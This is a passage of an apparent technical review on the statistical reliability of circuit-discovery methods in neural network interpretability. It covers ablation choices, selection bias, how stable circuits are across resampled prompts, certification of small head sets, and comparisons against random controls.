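| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

Lower scores are better, so the exact method did better three times and worse three times. On a second measure, where circuits score better the more strongly they perform the task, it did better twice and worse four times.

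Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the importance scores. The program maximises the sum of the connections' separate scores, but faithfulness depends on how the connections work together. In the OR network, for example, both heads would have an ablation score of zero, so an exact optimiser could leave out both without lowering the total.

The comparison suggests that a better optimiser won't help much if it's optimising the wrong objective. It doesn't measure how much greedy forward selection loses, because that method recomputes every score after each pick.

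### Association and intervention

Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders often choose features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then ablate or strengthen those features to change it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether that correlation predicts how much changing a feature affects the behaviour. They tested GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2 on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others, so selection bias can't explain the results.

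Two numbers were computed for each chosen feature. The probe coefficient, a measure of association, is the slope from a regression of the model's output (the log-probability of the answer) on how far the final token's activations point in the feature's direction. The attribution is the average gradient of the output in that direction, which predicts the effect of a small intervention that pushes the activations that way.

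They also ablated single features and checked whether each number correctly predicted a rise or fall in the output. For these ablations, they multiplied the gradients on each prompt by the actual change in activations.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Correct direction, gradient | Correct direction, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
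| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

A researcher who read the probe coefficient as the effect of an intervention would typically overstate that effect by a factor of 20 to 35. The attribution matched the effects of small pushes almost perfectly, as expected of a derivative. The ablations are a harder test because removing a feature can be a large change.

The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe reads only the final token, where many features never fire, so it often predicted zero. In three of the models, the probe predicted a negligible effect for about a third of the ablations where the gradient did not. A probe that averaged over all tokens mostly fixed this problem, but it still overstated the effects overall.

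More prompts can't fix this in general, because association only shows how the network behaves in situations that occur. Suppose two features always fire together and equally strongly, and the network uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, yet changing it alone doesn't affect the output. If the network used only the first feature instead, every prompt would give the same activations and the same output, so a researcher couldn't learn which feature the network uses from any number of prompts. They could learn this by intervening to change one feature without the other.

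Guo and colleagues prove that if an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they never vary across prompts, data from those prompts are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The theorem applies to correlations, significance tests and any other statistic computed only from activations and outputs.

A lack of data may have caused part of this problem in their experiment. They analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the activations of eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical push therefore lay outside the variation they had observed. Larger groups would have covered more directions, but would not have separated features that always fire together.

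The choice of score also affected which features ranked highest. The researchers chose up to ten features per task with each method and ablated them on held-out prompts. For every model and task, features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. This is unsurprising, since attribution estimates the effect of an intervention and the others don't. Compared with features chosen by FDFI, a more elaborate measure of association that allows for dependence between features, those chosen by attribution had larger effects on average in three models and smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B.

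### Different ablations find different heads

A search that ablates or patches at every step carries out the intervention, so it avoids this problem. But researchers still have to choose what replaces the normal activations, and that choice can change which components look important.

The blog post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* gives a small example, a search for the head that drives a feature in Gemma-2-2B which responds to repeated words. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%. Replacing the output with its average raised the activity by 7%, and no other head in that layer reduced it noticeably. The test used 2,000 sequences, so sampling error can't account for such a large gap. More likely, later parts of the network respond unpredictably to an output of exactly zero because no head produces one in training.

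The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects which components they find. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two methods on the task of completing the years of a war. One replaces part of the prompt with similar text, and the other adds random noise to the network's representation of that part. In results averaged over 300 prompts, the two methods pointed to mostly different heads in GPT-2 small, with only two in common. Several of the heads found with similar text also appear in an earlier analysis of this task.

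Sometimes two methods give different answers and both are right, because they answer different questions. Averaging the activations outside the Mary-and-John circuit keeps the information that a name should come next. Setting them to zero removes it, so the circuit has to include heads that supply it. Researchers then need to choose which behaviour to explain, and they can't settle that by testing more prompts.

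### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. The better circuit was again the one whose answers agreed more with the intact network's, measured on 100 separate prompts with activations from other prompts replacing everything outside the circuit. For the year task, it was the one that more often gave a later year. This standard measures behaviour, so a circuit could meet it without containing the mechanism the network uses. They calculated the faithfulness score by comparing the circuit's full output probabilities with the network's on another 100 prompts.

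A pair was misranked if the score preferred the circuit that did worse by this standard. They tested circuits that EAP-IG had found for four language-model tasks. They also took published circuits and swapped some of their connections for others at random. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in agreement when the score chose wrongly:

| Replacement used for the score | EAP-IG circuits, four tasks | Randomly edited circuits, year task |
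|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts (resampling) | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 4.4% (1.2 points) |
| Averages | 46.2% (1.5 points) | 6.2% (1.1 points) |
| Zeros | 37.6% (1.4 points) | 53.4% (25.5 points) |

When the score used averages, it was barely better than chance at choosing between EAP-IG circuits. But the circuits in those pairs were nearly equally good, and 100 prompts can't reliably separate them. If a circuit agrees with the network 98% of the time, the standard error of its measured agreement is about 1.4 points. Two circuits' errors partly cancel because both are tested on the same prompts, but some of the 24.4% and 46.2% is probably the sampling error that this view considers secondary. Some of the 46.2% also arises because the score used averages while the standard used activations from other prompts.

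The results with zeros are much harder to attribute to chance. On the year task, the worse circuit scored better in more than half of the pairs, and that circuit was worse by 25 points on average. Geng and colleagues also used small networks that researchers had built to contain a known circuit. In one of these, a randomly edited circuit scored better than the known one in 72% of comparisons with zeros, and choosing it lost 61 points on average. With activations from other prompts, the edited circuit scored better in only 1% of comparisons.

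Large errors are less common when activations are replaced with those from other prompts instead of zeros, but they still occur. Among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, 12% of the misranked pairs differed by at least five points with activations from other prompts, compared with 65% with zeros. Scores based on differences between logits or probabilities also misranked circuits, so the problem isn't specific to one formula.

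Geng and colleagues blame the replaced activations, which force the circuit to work in conditions that never occur in the intact network. Their experiment with restoring normal activations supports this explanation, since for 96 of the 100 pairs at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and the fresh ones. But they made up to fifty attempts per pair, so some rankings may have switched for other reasons.

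Which components seem important can even depend on whether the score uses only the model's top answer or its full range of answers. *Ghost Heads Across Training* reports on heads in the language model OLMo-3-7B that seem important when the score is based on the top answer, but have almost no effect on the probabilities of the possible answers. This is possibly because two answers are almost tied, so a tiny change in their probabilities can change which one ranks first. The two scores agreed on most components. These heads were most prominent just after the training objective changed, then faded, so a researcher who relied on the top answer could choose different heads depending on when in training they looked.

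## Do the chosen components and their scores hold up on new prompts?

Suppose a search picks ten heads that score 0.88. The researcher can then write a new sample of prompts, score the same ten heads on it to see whether the score falls, and repeat the whole search on it to see whether different heads are picked.

Selection bias exists because the choice of components depends on the sample. If the search returned the same ten heads from every possible sample, their score would be right on average. But a score that holds up on new prompts doesn't guarantee that the search would choose the same heads again. Several heads may be about equally good, and with thousands of prompts, the score of the luckiest one is overstated by very little.

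Far more researchers have repeated a search than have compared a circuit's scores on old and new prompts, so there is better evidence about whether the same components are chosen again than about whether their scores hold up. Researchers who repeat a search usually report the overlap between two circuits as the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 10 heads that share 8 contain 12 different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.5, each shares two-thirds of its components with the other.

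### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

For each connection e, Méloux and colleagues define the expected effect that a search tries to estimate as

$$\mu_e=E_{(x,x')\sim D}\left[S(e,x,x')\right]$$

Here x is a normal prompt, x′ is its corrupted version and D is the distribution of such pairs. S is the change in the output when connection e carries its activation from x′ instead of x. A selection rule turns the sample averages of S into a circuit, for example by keeping the connections with the largest averages. A tiny error in an average can move a connection across the cutoff, so slightly different estimates can produce a very different circuit.

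In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of every connection on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP, the single-gradient version of EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that a finite sample is an unreliable basis for finding stable circuits, but this depends on the sample size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to tell a strong connection from a weak one, but not to rank thousands of connections with similar effects.

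They then repeated the search with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment they used the bootstrap, with 100 redraws of the original prompts. In others they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. These are the average overlaps between the resulting circuits:

| Task and model | Redrawn prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
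| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mary-and-John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary-and-John, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a fresh sample of the same size, so the two overlaps should be similar. The new datasets probably differed from the original in some other way, such as their size. The circuits' error rates also suggest this, since in Llama the circuits gave a different answer from the full network on 66% of Mary-and-John prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with the new datasets.

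In Méloux and colleagues' results for Llama Instruct, redrawing the data by bootstrap greatly changed which components were in the circuits but hardly changed how well the circuits performed. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuit from the original data disagreed with the network 69% of the time, and the circuits from redrawn data also averaged 69%. The errors were 20% and 21% on the year task, and both were 75% on subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues take the high errors under the bootstrap as a sign that circuits don't generalise well to small changes in the data. These figures suggest otherwise, because the circuits for two of the three tasks were already bad on the original data. Gradient-based circuits sometimes are. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 17 of 59 circuits found with EAP scored below 0.3 on the same kind of prompt they came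 from.

Small circuits also make the overlap look worse. Across different settings, the Mary-and-John circuits in Llama Instruct had only 3 to 12 connections. If two circuits of seven connections share five, their overlap is only 5/9, or 0.56.

Some connections do recur. For the year task in GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the resampling and the details of the method together and collected 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared at least once, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits and seven in over 80%. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8, meaning about nine in ten connections stay the same. Of their combinations of task and model, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement met this threshold, with every resample giving an identical circuit.

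### Stable rankings elsewhere

Other researchers have found much more stable membership, especially with larger parts of the network. *CircuitKIT* reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for circuits of whole heads and blocks of neurons, again found with EAP-IG, across 12 combinations of model and task. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) studies a model that handles images and text. Two random halves of the data, with only 200 examples each, shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, so a larger sample would change this ranking very little. Changing the source of the images left a median of 84 heads in common. Changing the type of question left 55, and redefining the score by measuring attention from different tokens left 49.

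Where sampling error causes the instability, more data should reduce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) confirms this for image models. It found 20 circuits for each class of image, each circuit from a different sample of 128 images, then repeated this with other sample sizes. The circuits became steadily more consistent as the samples grew.

A circuit's effect can also hold up when its membership changes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of sparse autoencoder features to reduce unwanted behaviour in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits from two samples of examples had an overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. They reduced the behaviour by 0.175 and 0.073, with standard deviations between samples of only 0.011 and 0.003. The method averages the directions of all the features in the circuit, so replacing some of the connections changes the result little. But two samples are too few to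 estimate a standard deviation well.

### A more accurate gradient score

Part of the instability comes from the gradient estimates, and a better estimate can remove that part. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in K small steps. Let aₖ be an activation after k steps and gₖ the gradient of the output with respect to it. The two scores are

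$$\text{EAP-IG}=\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\qquad\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step.

Suppose one connection's activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 5. If the gradient is constant within each step, the connection changes the output by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is its CEAP score. Its EAP-IG score is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. A second connection, whose activation moves evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 2, scores 2 under both methods. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first connection higher, although the second has the larger effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that CEAP never misranks connections in this way when the output is a sum of separate effects.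 Real networks are more complicated, but each layer does add its results to a running total.

They tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with samples of 1,000 prompts from datasets of about 10,000. For each task, template and circuit size, they found a circuit from each of four samples and compared all six pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in some cases and about as much in others. They present these results as curves and don't give an average improvement. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

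CEAP can't remove the variation in connections' true effects across prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly and still found a standard deviation of about half the mean. Only more prompts reduce the resulting sampling error.

### Different templates, different circuits

Larger samples also don't help if the circuit depends on the wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher took 1,000 prompts from one task with many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways.

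I would expect some of this because the templates are not all rewordings of each other. In "The guard from the villages", the next verb agrees with the first noun, whereas in "The guards that the village", it agrees with the second. A network may well need different heads to find the subject in each. The paraphrases in the table above changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80. Even so, a search that averages over several templates may return a mixture that doesn't match the circuit for any one of them.

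### Variation from prompt to prompt

A circuit with a good average score can do very badly on individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure how far the faithfulness score is from 1 on each prompt. In one agreement template, the distance was small for most prompts but about 20 for one. They had searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, so the large distance didn't come from having to fit one circuit to several prompts.

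They call this variation largely benign because most of it comes from dividing by the network's effect on each prompt. Suppose a circuit's output differs from the network's by 2. If the network's effect on that prompt is 5, the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. If the effect is 0.1, the same gap gives a distance of 20. In their data, the prompts with extreme distances usually had network effects near zero, and the gap before division tended to be smaller on those prompts.

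Division explains only part of the variation in the per-prompt ratios, since circuits of a fixed size still do relatively worse on prompts with weak effects. When the network responds more strongly, most of the increase comes from the connections that were already the most important. Connections outside the circuit therefore account for a larger share of the total on prompts with a weak response. The variation is a problem for a search that averages the per-prompt ratios, but not for a researcher who interprets the extreme values correctly.

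Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often the same components recur across examples of one task. They studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with about two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they scored all components once and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then calculated how much of each example's list belonged to the task's circuit:

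| Components | EAP-IG (median) | RelP, another gradient-based method (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The figures are high partly because there are few components to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks of neurons, so the top 10% is 23 components. The task circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of blocks. If all 23 components are blocks, any two examples must share at least 20 of them. Switching methods also changed a circuit's components more than switching tasks did. Circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

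A new sample could still give nearly the same circuit, despite the low figures for neurons. If a neuron is on the list for 55% of all possible examples, its share in a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it will pass the 50% cutoff in nearly every sample. On 200 held-out examples, ablating the few neurons that passed removed about half of the models' original accuracy, beyond what ablating random neurons removed. Li and Subramani don't compare this with the loss on the examples used for selection, so we can't tell whether the effect was smaller on new examples.

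### Smallest sets with known answers

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible set from a limited pool of heads to find the right answer, which is needed to measure how often a search is wrong. The tests used GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from each other only in their random seeds.

The test uses pairs of Mary-and-John prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. Each trial runs the model on one prompt and replaces the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from the other prompt. The trial succeeds if the model now ranks the other prompt's answer above the original one. A set counts as big enough if it succeeds on more than 90% of pairs. Because the test leaves the rest of the model running, it doesn't show whether the heads would work with everything else ablated.

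For each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects on 1,024 pairs. They then tested all 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 other pairs and treated the resulting success rates as the true ones. To cover small sets that include heads outside these 14, they also tested each head alone and every pair of heads among all 144.

| Model | Heads needed | True success rate of the best set | Median interventions to certify the claim |
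|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 2 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 2 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 2 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 2 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 2 | 95.6% | 656 |

Next, they simulated a researcher who tests every candidate set on the same sample and claims that a small set is enough if any candidate passes. They raised the threshold to half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, which made the claim false. The researcher would still have made the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

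Almost none of this is selection bias. A single set chosen in advance would also pass by luck quite often when its true rate is so close to the threshold. For the six best sets in the table, the binomial formula gives an average 38% chance of passing by luck with 100 prompts and 17% with 2,000. He and colleagues found nearly the same rates with more than a hundred candidates. The other candidates added little to the chance of passing because one set was clearly the best in each model.

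Candidates are closer together in their experiments with small recurrent networks, which have six hidden units and track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 42 candidate sets of up to three units, and each gets its own trials. In one case the best set was half a percentage point below a 90% threshold, with the runner-up not far behind. With 100 trials per set, at least one set passed 59% of the time, compared with about 39% for a set chosen in advance, so choosing among candidates did a lot of harm. It did little harm with 1,000 trials per set, where the rates were 32% and about 29%. When all 42 sets were exactly at the threshold, at least one passed almost every time even with 1,000 trials each, compared with just under half the time for a set chosen in advance.

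### The score from the search itself

A study of Pythia-160M by He and colleagues came closest to testing a greedy search's score. The model, like the previous one, has 144 heads. The study covered 56 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from ten training runs, and used 1,000 prompt pairs for each of four tasks. At the end of training, all ten runs were at least 90% accurate on the Mary-and-John task, but the smallest sufficient sets found ranged from one to five heads.

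For each checkpoint and task, they took the 24 heads with the largest individual effects and ran a beam search over them on the first 256 pairs. At each size, the search kept the four best sets of heads and tried adding each remaining head to each set. Greedy forward selection is the same search with only one set kept. They then tested the three best sets of each size on all 1,000 pairs to get the true rates.

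This gave them 855 false claims that a set with one head fewer would be enough. The search's own scores on the 256 pairs supported 151 of these claims, or 18%. When the researchers retested the candidates on 100 pairs drawn at random from the 1,000, they accepted 12% of the false claims, and with 2,000 random draws they accepted 3.1%. The error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so 256 random pairs should give about 8%. Using the search's own scores led to about twice the error rate expected from a random sample of the same size, which is consistent with selection bias.

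Easy prompts are another possible explanation. The search used the same 256 pairs for every checkpoint, so there were only four selection samples, one for each task. If one of them happened to contain easy prompts, many scores would be too high at once, even without selection. But the 256 pairs were also among the 1,000 used to define the true scores, which hides some of the bias. A score that is 3 points too high compared with all 1,000 pairs is 4 points too high compared with the 744 that the search didn't use. The result also counts wrong claims, so it doesn't measure how many points the scores would fall.

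### What certainty costs

He and colleagues propose a certificate that limits the risk of a false claim to 5%. For each candidate set, the researcher keeps a running measure of how much better the results so far fit a success rate above the threshold than one at or below it. The researcher takes a weighted average of these measures and makes the claim once the average reaches 20. If the claim is false, the chance that the average ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the average after every prompt and use the results to choose which set to test next.

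The cost depends on how far the best set's true success rate μ is from the threshold τ. Any such certificate needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

interventions, where one intervention tests one set on one pair of prompts. The denominator is close to (μ − τ)²/(2τ(1 − τ)) when the gap is small, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. For the three heads in GPT-2 small, which clear the threshold by half a point, the minimum is about 19,000. The actual certificate took nearly 94,000. The two heads in seed 81 clear it by 7.5 points, and certifying them took only 391.

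The certificates were wrong far less often than the simple estimates. None of the 3,600 trials with false claims about the GPT-2 models ended in a certificate. In the Pythia study, 0.1% of 171,000 trials did.

They also ran the full procedure on seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, in 16 combinations of model and task. They used a beam search on 256 pairs to find candidate sets, then estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot on up to 4,000 further pairs. Before testing on new prompts, they wrote down their claims and how many interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The other three involved sets whose success rates were within about a tenth of a percentage point of a 98% threshold. Every certified set also passed on a separate validation sample of at least 5,000 pairs.

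This shows that small sets of heads can hold up very well on new prompts of the same kind. It doesn't show that the search's scores were accurate, because the researchers based their claims on the pilot and required a set to beat the threshold there by at least 0.2 points. The certificates took about 335,000 interventions in total, compared with 8 million for the searches and pilots.

Proving that no smaller set works takes more computation, because the researcher has to rule out each one. Ruling out all single heads took around a thousand interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000. The researchers established the exact size of the smallest set this way in six of the 16 combinations.

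### Applying these results to greedy search

Méloux and colleagues; Wu, Tonin and Cevher; and Li and Subramani scored each component once and kept those with the highest scores. In the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tried every subset of the pool, and in the other models they used beam search. None of these experiments used plain greedy forward selection.

When heads are redundant, a greedy search probably chooses a less stable set than a ranking does. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable, as in the OR network. Ranking heads by their effects when added to an empty set puts both A and B in the top ten on almost any sample, but a greedy search keeps only whichever looks slightly better. Even if the other nine heads never change, half of all pairs of searches will disagree about A and B. Those pairs will share nine of the eleven distinct heads they choose, an overlap of 0.82.

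When a search adds heads one at a time, an early mistake can also affect every later choice. In GPT-2 small, the best single head succeeds on only 7% of pairs, the best two on 47% and the best three on 90.5%. With 100 pairs, a 7% success rate has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a search that compares success rates could easily start with the wrong head. It would then add the heads that work best with that one, and might end up with a different set.

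A greedy search is also likely to inflate a set's score more than ranking does, because it maximises the same score that researchers then report. Ranking picks the components with the largest separate effects, which are only loosely related to the faithfulness of the whole set. The 18% error rate from the Pythia study is therefore a better guide for a greedy search than any of the overlap figures, although a beam search compares more sets and may inflate the score slightly more.

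## Do chosen components beat random ones?

A chosen set's score can hold up on new prompts and still be unimpressive if random sets of the same size score nearly as well. Researchers test a random set's sufficiency by keeping only that set working, and its necessity by ablating it. They often match the layers as well as the size, because some layers matter more than others. *LAWFUL* used a different kind of control, which changed the activations rather than the components.

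### The best of a search against the average of random draws

The usual comparison favors the chosen set because it was picked for its high scores and the random sets were not. In the earlier example, 144 equally good heads had independent errors and a standard error of 0.05 on 100 prompts. If their true effects are all zero and the measured effects are additive, the ten best-looking heads will still score about 0.96 together. Random sets of ten heads, scored on the same prompts, will average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The chosen set beats that average by more than six standard deviations, even though no head has any effect. Drawing more random sets would make the result look more convincing without removing the bias.

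Researchers should make the comparison on fresh prompts, where the chosen heads in this example would also score about 0. Even then, beating the average is easy, because components really do differ in importance and any search that improves on guesswork will find an above-average set. The best of 200 random sets will look about 2.7 standard deviations better than average, and it will stay above average on fresh prompts to the extent that the sets really differ.

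### Rerunning the whole search

A fairer control runs the entire search on a case where there is nothing to find. For the Mary-and-John task, a researcher could toss a coin for each prompt to decide which name counts as correct, then search for heads that favour the "correct" names. This is Freedman's noise experiment with heads instead of predictors. The researcher would have to compare raw logit differences, because the faithfulness score divides by the intact network's effect, which is close to zero when the answers are random. In the example above, the search would again return ten heads with a score of about 0.96, which would show that the original result was worthless.

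Shuffling the answers shows how well a search can do by luck on one sample of prompts. Researchers can also run the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights, to see how well it can do when training has put no mechanism in the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning these reruns into a test. Let T be the result of the real search and T₁ to T_B the results of B searches on null cases. Then

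$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 null searches does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper argues that such tests need not take much compute, since several kinds of null take at most one run of the network. That is true for simple methods, but a greedy search for ten heads on 100 prompts takes 139,500 runs of the ablated network, so 20 null searches would take about 2.8 million. The component studies discussed below all compared a finished set with random sets instead, which takes less compute.

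### Explanations found in untrained networks

The case for these nulls is that interpretability methods often return plausible explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Exhaustive searches of toy networks also found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

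In the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin on every layer. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real network did significantly better than the copies.

Fresh data would not have exposed this, because the researchers had already tested each probe on sentences left out of its training data. Probes trained on random networks do predict better than chance. Random networks give different words different activations, so a probe can probably learn which words go with good reviews.

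BERT's middle layers pass this test for parts of speech, beating the random copies. In another experiment, researchers predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations. For comparison, they kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38. By its last layers, the trained network was clearly better than the randomised copies. Someone who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited those layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

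The paper recommends that researchers test their findings against explicit alternatives of this kind and report which ones they used. This advice seems right for component searches too, although experiments on probes can't show how high a greedy search would score in an untrained network.

### Six heads in a particle-physics network

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared a circuit with 200 random sets of attention heads. Their network classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a collider, by whether they came from a top quark. They switched off each of 16 attention heads in turn and kept the six whose removal most reduced the network's confidence on top-quark jets. Then they switched off the other ten and measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random top-quark jet a higher score than a random background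 jet. Guessing gives 0.5, and the intact network reached 0.979.

The six chosen heads scored 0.953. The 200 random sets averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight of them (4%) scored at least as high as the chosen heads. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so an estimated 320 sets would score at least that high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 140 to 620.

The average and standard deviation summarize the random sets' scores poorly, because a few sets fell below 0.65 and lowered the average, while several exceeded 0.93. The chosen set of six heads is at the 96th percentile of the random sets, but it is only two-thirds of a standard deviation above their average, which on a bell curve would be about the 75th percentile. Counting the random sets that do at least as well as the chosen set avoids this problem and gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045, just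 below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Sampling error explains very little of this, since Rai and Ganguly computed the AUC on 50,000 jets. A more likely reason for so many equally good sets is that ranking heads one at a time ignores redundancy. The two chosen heads in the first layer have nearly parallel outputs, as do the three in the second. A greedy search on the AUC itself would tend to avoid near-duplicates and might well have found a better set of six.

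The random sets were also easy to beat in one respect. Three of the four heads in the third layer had no significant effect on their own, and most random sets include at least one of these three, while the chosen set has no heads from that layer. Only 96 of the 8,008 possible sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. Testing all 96 would have taken about half as many evaluations as testing the 200 random sets, and would have given the chosen set's exact rank among them.

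Rai and Ganguly argue that their circuit is still special because its heads have clear roles as sources, relays and a readout. But they based those roles on patching experiments that covered only the six chosen heads, so the heads in the other sets might have roles that are just as clear.

### Random heads from the same layers

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared chosen attention heads with random ones in three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. For each task, Xu picked five heads by where they direct their attention, such as from the end of the prompt to a name, and ablated them together. Xu then ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, first for the chosen heads and then for the random sets (average ± standard deviation). A negative number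 means accuracy rose.

| Task and chosen heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John, heads that attend to the right name | −7; −2.7 ± 4.0 | 17; 9.6 ± 8.8 | 18; 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Mary-and-John, heads that attend to the repeated name | 33; 4.4 ± 7.3 | 32; 6.6 ± 9.3 | −1; 10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Later year | 69; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.6; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5; 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Next item in a sequence | 38; 21.0 ± 29.5 | 80.5; 57.5 ± 18.1 | 2; 21.3 ± 31.7 |

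The chosen heads did clearly more damage than the random heads in five of the twelve cases, but less damage in three others. The expected attention pattern therefore does not guarantee that a head matters.

OLMo's result on sequences such as the days of the week shows why a large drop in accuracy isn't conclusive without a control. The intact model got 80.5% right, and ablating the five chosen heads left it unable to do the task at all. But all five are in the first layer, which processes the input for every later layer, and losing any five heads there does great harm. Losing the chosen heads was only 1.3 standard deviations worse than losing random ones. Ten random draws are also too few for a formal test at the 5% level, because even if no random set matched the chosen one, the p-value would be 1/11, or 0.09.

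Xu summarises these comparisons as ratios, which can mislead. The Mary-and-John heads in OLMoE have a ratio of 34 because the random sets' average effect happened to be close to zero. That average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a different random sample could have given a very different ratio. The difference between the chosen heads' effect and the random average, about 17 points, is more informative.

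Many researchers use a single random set as their control. Xu did so at first, and with one set, OLMo's chosen heads looked twice as damaging as random ones on sequences, rather than 1.4 times. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), describes a worse case. When Xu ablated one random set of heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy on a copying task rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%, so the original control was the most extreme of the nine. Xu tried to find out why but could not.

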